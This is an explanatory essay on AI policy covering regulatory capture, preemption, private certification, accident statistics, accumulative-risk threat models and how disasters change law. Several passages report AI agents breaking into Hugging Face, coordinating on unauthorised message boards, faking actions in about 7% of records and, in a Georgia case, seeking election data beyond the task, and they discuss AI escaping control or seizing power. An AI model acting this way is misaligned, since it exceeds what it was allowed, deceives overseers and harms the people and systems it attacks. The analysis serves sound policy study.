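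Newsom's veto still doesn't prove capture. His objection to regulating models based on their size and cost was reasonable, and several academics with no large AI company to protect also opposed the bill. Showing capture would require evidence that he would have signed the bill without industry pressure and that the bill would have left the public better off.

SB 53 is a mixed case. Anthropic had published its own safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring one demanded little new from it and more from competitors that had done less, which resembles the bootleggers' motive. But the law exempts small companies from most of its duties and gives the public new information, so it is a poor example of a rule that keeps rivals out. Its weaknesses are more consistent with pressure for light rules. For example, an earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final version does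 not.

New York weakened its RAISE Act after industry opposition and negotiations with the governor. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

### Preemption and election money

The broadest attempt to avoid rules was a push for preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban would have covered laws on chatbots and faked images as well as laws on catastrophe, so people worried about either kind of harm had reason to oppose it.

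Supporters of preemption fairly argue that complying with 50 different sets of rules is expensive, particularly for small firms. A strong federal law that replaced those rules could serve the public well. The 2025 proposal offered no such law and would mostly have left a gap, which makes it the clearest example of an attempt to prevent regulation. Because the proposal failed, it was at most attempted capture.

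In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI rules, but a president can't repeal a state law by order.

Fear of a rival country often supports deregulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety rules will make a country more secure by helping it dominate AI. Talk of danger does help companies avoid rules in this case, but the danger is that China or the United States will win the race, rather than that AI will kill everyone.

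Companies and investors have also put money into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped to start Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It announced more than $100 million in funding. It supports a single national policy on AI, and one of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Birhane and colleagues write that Mark Zuckerberg also helped form Leading the Future, but his company, Meta, set up its own super PAC.

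Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, though those in it who oppose state rules began with at least five times as much money. Anthropic's gift could also be self-interested, since the company markets itself as the careful one.

### Private oversight and the White House accord

Some proposals would regulate AI through private bodies. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Under an early version, developers could have used a model's certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted the bill, and Ball, who was a fellow there, had proposed a similar scheme that gave developers legal protection in return for certification.

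SB 813 could lead to capture because developers would choose among competing certifiers. Certifiers that approved models easily would win business from stricter ones, and people injured by a certified model would face a stronger defence in court. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it in his own proposal. Future victims would have the most to lose, but they can't organise against the bill because they haven't been harmed yet.

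The R Street Institute also prefers private governance and expects market competition to punish careless certifiers. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example, but they are a poor one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies selling mortgage investments paid the agencies to rate those investments, and the agencies gave their highest rating to many that later collapsed.

AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It fits neither kind of capture well, because its purpose is to make audits more trustworthy. Stigler's argument still suggests a risk that, if registration became expensive, large accounting firms could end up with the AI auditing market to themselves.

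The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord needed no vote in Congress, critics had no bill to amend or defeat.

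The accord matches the pattern Yew and Judge describe, in which companies offer voluntary safety measures and keep control of them. Whether it amounts to capture depends on what it replaces. If states keep enforcing their own laws, a voluntary promise of an outside audit is a small gain. The promise would do harm if Congress treated it as a reason to override Illinois's audit requirement, which a court can enforce.

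### Safeguards against capture

The best evidence on safeguards comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

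Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI company's safety framework, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But the experiment suggests that Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result isn't enough, because an auditor has a reason to please a developer that can choose whether to hire it again. A state could assign auditors at random and charge developers a flat fee for the audits.

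Jobs can create a similar conflict. Birhane and colleagues found 10 prominent cases of people moving between government and the AI industry in the articles they studied, and in four of them officials still held a stake in a company. In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated would reduce the temptation, but it could discourage engineers from working for the government, which badly needs them.

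Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and civil society, funding AI research independently of the companies, and requiring more openness about who meets officials. These measures address the channels of industry influence that their experts named most often, but nobody has yet tested them on AI policy. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people who can test the most advanced models. An agency with such staff can check a developer's claim that a rule is impossible to meet or that a model is safe.

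Published comments also let outsiders compare what companies ask for with what agencies do. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Universities and civil society groups already supply more evidence than businesses do, so paying for more of their work could help. Publication has limits, since another study that Tran and colleagues cite found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies referred to led to no change in the binding text. A public log of private meetings would fill part of the gap by showing which companies had spoken to officials before a rule changed.

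## Do smaller disasters predict larger ones, and do they lead to better rules?

Small accidents are a useful warning of larger ones when both have the same cause, but can be badly misleading when the causes differ. Disasters produce new rules mostly where somebody has already drafted them. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 prompted inquiries, bills and promises, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

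### The accident pyramid

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known claim about small and large accidents in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these figures as a pyramid, and many concluded that preventing less serious accidents would reduce the number of serious ones in proportion.

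That often fails, because minor and fatal accidents tend to have different causes. Suppose a building firm has 300 accidents a year. In 290 of them a worker slips or gets a cut, with a one in 10,000 chance of dying. In the other 10 a worker falls from a height, with a one in 20 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is

290 × 1/10,000 + 10 × 1/20 = 0.529

If the firm halves the slips and cuts, its accident count falls by 48%, but its expected deaths fall by less than 3%. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, the company had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

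Near misses are much better warnings when they have the same cause as the larger disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to send other plants clearer instructions, but the company had not done so by March 1979, when the same fault and the same mistake melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

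A miscalculated benefit or a flattering chatbot is therefore poor evidence about whether an AI agent could escape its developer's control. Earlier misbehaviour by agents is more relevant, but someone who counts only break-ins would miss some of these warnings. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, two months before they used one to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

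### How bad could the worst accident be?

Even when accidents share a cause, counting them doesn't show how bad the worst will be. That depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as the death toll rises. Suppose the share of fatal accidents that kill at least x people is

1 / x^k

If k is 1, the share is inversely proportional to the toll, so one fatal accident in 1,000 kills at least 1,000 people. If k is 2, the share is inversely proportional to the square of the toll, so only one in a million kills that many.

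| Deaths in one accident | Share of fatal accidents at least this bad, k = 1 | Share, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | one in 10 | one in 100 |
| 1,000 | one in 1,000 | one in a million |
| 1 million | one in a million | one in a trillion |

The average toll also depends heavily on k. If k is 2, the average is about two deaths. If k is 1 and no accident can kill more than 8 billion people, the average is about 24, and most of that comes from accidents too rare to appear in a short record. In that case, the worst of 100 fatal accidents would typically have killed between 100 and 200 people, so an analyst who averaged the record would usually get a figure that was far too low. A court that used punitive damages to charge in advance for a possible catastrophe would have the same difficulty.

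A short record can't distinguish the two cases well. The chance that 20 fatal accidents include none with 10 or more deaths is 82% if k is 2 and 12% if k is 1. With 50 accidents, the chances are 61% and 0.5%, so a record with none that large is much better evidence that k is 2 rather than 1.

AI has no suitable record even that long. The best-documented fatal events are car crashes, which can kill only people in or near the vehicles. Most of the disputed chatbot cases involve one or two deaths, and there is no known case of an escaped AI agent killing anyone. Combining these into one record would mix causes whose worst outcomes have little in common. By comparison, Aaron Clauset and colleagues had records of thousands of deadly attacks when they estimated in 2007 that k was about 1.4 for terrorism.

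### Could many lesser harms add up to a collapse?

An extreme outcome might not need one enormous accident. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine with what she calls an accumulative one. It would develop in four steps:

1. Different AI systems cause separate harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, intrusive surveillance and job losses.
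2. The harms spread between parts of society, as when unemployment feeds political unrest.
3. They weaken the institutions that would normally repair the damage, so each new harm does more damage than it would have done alone.
4. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

In her example, set in 2040, hackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and years of faked videos have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

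Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, looks more closely at the third step and describes four ways in which AI could weaken a society's ability to respond:

- Inequality and unemployment could turn people against the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could buy protection from the harms and lose interest in fixing them.
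- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what was wrong.

The result might be a lasting dictatorship, or a world where competing AI systems make most decisions and nobody can take back control. Bales also thinks a society in this condition would find it harder to resist an AI system that tried to seize power. He considers all of this plausible enough to study, but doesn't claim that any of it is likely.

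The obvious objection is that societies adapt. Suppose five shocks hit a country, and the first does 10 units of damage. If each shock weakens the country so that the next does 50% more damage, the total is 132 units. If the country learns from each shock so that the next does 20% less, the total is 34. The argument depends on which case is closer to the truth, which Bales doesn't try to settle. He acknowledges that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, but concentrates on scenarios in which the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones.

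Data on recovery could help test whether harms accumulate. If hospitals took longer to restore services after each cyberattack of similar size, that would suggest the attacks were weakening them. Faster recovery would count against accumulation. Accumulation would also look more likely if a scandal in one field made people ignore accurate warnings in another. Kasirzadeh wants governments to monitor such effects, though she says it remains an open question which signals would show that a society was close to a threshold. Without a test agreed in advance, people who already believe that harms accumulate could treat every new harm as confirmation.

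There is little evidence so far that present AI harms will end in collapse. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results up to now. Kasirzadeh cites COVID-19 to show how quickly a local crisis can spread through a connected world, but the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines within a year. The argument that present harms could lead to collapse is still a good reason to protect the institutions that deal with emergencies.

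### When disasters change the law

Societies adapt partly by changing their rules, and political scientists have studied when disasters lead to such changes. A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Birkland (1998) reports in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most such events change which issues dominate a field. Interest groups then compete over what the disaster means, with some trying to widen the issue and others trying to contain it. Birkland (2018) warns against assuming that an event will speed up the policies that address the real problem.

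Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it, and the Washington Post published her story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a new US drug law less than three months later. Congress could move that fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959 and already had a bill.

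The law gave the FDA more control over when a drug could go on sale. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. The disaster quickly produced a strong law, but people still disagree about whether the law is good. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Its supporters credit it with making rigorous clinical trials standard.

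The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage, and Birkland credits public outrage with ending a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The Three Mile Island accident led to less action in Congress. It released very little radiation, its effects were hard to see, and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act without Congress, and it ordered better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans.

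In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. They got in through a flaw the company had failed to repair, so the cause was clear. Congress made it free to freeze credit records, but it passed no general law on data security. Legislators had proposed such laws for years without agreeing on whether to override state laws or let victims sue.

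| Event | Clear cause? | Ready proposal? | Agency able to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | yes | yes | yes | a new law within three months of the press story |
| Exxon Valdez | yes | yes, though long blocked | yes | a new law after 17 months |
| Three Mile Island | several causes | no agreed bill | yes | new agency rules, little from Congress |
| Equifax | yes | bills, but no agreement | only partly | free credit freezes and a legal settlement |

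Four chosen cases can't prove a rule, and these three conditions aren't always enough. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, senators had a bill ready to expand background checks on gun buyers. It got 54 votes but needed 60, so a determined minority in the Senate was able to block a popular bill.

### Rules that fit the last accident

Lawmakers who act after a disaster may prevent only a repeat of it. After hijackers forced their way into cockpits in September 2001, regulators required stronger doors that pilots could lock from the inside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. Regulators had aimed the rule at attackers outside the cockpit, though the doors may still have prevented more deaths than they caused.

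The first proposal to follow the July intrusions has a similar weakness. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. This power could be valuable in an emergency, but OpenAI took a week after the attack to discover that the agents were its own, and until then the government wouldn't have known whose system to shut down.

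A rule about isolating agents during hacking tests would also be too narrow, because in the Georgia case Claude requested access to election data while doing ordinary statistical work. Rules that address the shared cause, such as a duty to record what agents do and to limit the credentials they can obtain, would cover both events.

### What followed the July intrusions

AI researchers use the term "warning shot" for a limited disaster that might lead people to take a larger danger seriously. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how such events lead to useful change. The July intrusions are the best test of this so far.

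*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that an accident alone would make developers slow down. In its model of a race between two developers, a disaster costs the leader and the follower the same amount. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion, and a disaster would cost each developer $10 billion whoever wins. If an accident raises the estimated cost to $50 billion, winning is still $100 billion better than losing. A developer that thinks its own AI system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. The model predicts that developers will slow down only if the accident leads to measures, such as liability, that alter what each stands to gain.

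OpenAI did slow down somewhat by pausing training for 11 days and shelving a release. That doesn't fit the model perfectly, perhaps because OpenAI suffered consequences after July that its rivals didn't. But the company made these decisions itself and could reverse them.

Legislators quickly demanded information. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He complained that outside investigators had been unable to question the model responsible for 95% of the attack activity, MeriTalk reports. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports both requests but adds that even narrow attempts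 to regulate technology companies have failed over the years. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley promoted a planned bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Some other responses had other causes. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

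| Response | Date in 2026 | Legal effect by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause and shelved release | September | none |
| Senate inquiry | from 9 September | a request for answers and records, but no new rule |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | announced 25 September | no duty on developers |
| White House accord | 29 September | none, because it is voluntary |
| FTC inquiry | confirmed 30 September | possible enforcement of existing law |
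| Federal bills on kill switches, liability and audits | from July | none unless Congress passes them |

Some binding law already existed, and SB 53's duty to report dangerous deception by a model may have applied. MeriTalk reports that about 7% of the agent records that investigators evaluated contained faked actions. OpenAI could reply that the faking was small in scale, as METR itself said. Illinois enacted its audit law in July, too soon for the intrusions to have influenced it much.

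Everett and Gold wrote in mid-September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But that question combined fear of AI with anger about electricity and land, so we can't tell from it how many voters were reacting to the intrusions.

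The new Congress will have proposals to work from. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. House members have also formed a group to advise Congress after AI failures. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, and legislators still disagree about preemption, as they did after the Equifax breach.

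The elections also didn't give Democrats enough votes to act alone. They are four short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him.

### Did chatbot deaths produce law faster?

Deaths linked to chatbots have led to binding rules, while the intrusions haven't yet. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. New York adopted safeguards for companion chatbots in May 2025, and California's governor signed SB 243 that October, so the first laws came seven months to a year after the suit. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the intrusions. No state had passed a companion chatbot law that soon after Garcia's suit either, so it is too early to say that deaths produce law faster.

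The chatbot cases were easier to legislate on because parents could testify about a child they had lost, and legislators could propose simple duties, such as referring users to a crisis line. Nobody was injured in July, and the remedies require technical knowledge that few legislatures have. But Congress hasn't passed a law on companion chatbots either, so part of the difference is between the states and Congress.

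The Grok images led to a binding rule, which took about as long as the first chatbot law. The EU adopted its ban on AI systems that produce such material about seven months after the images began to spread. Negotiators could add the ban to a package already moving through the EU's institutions.
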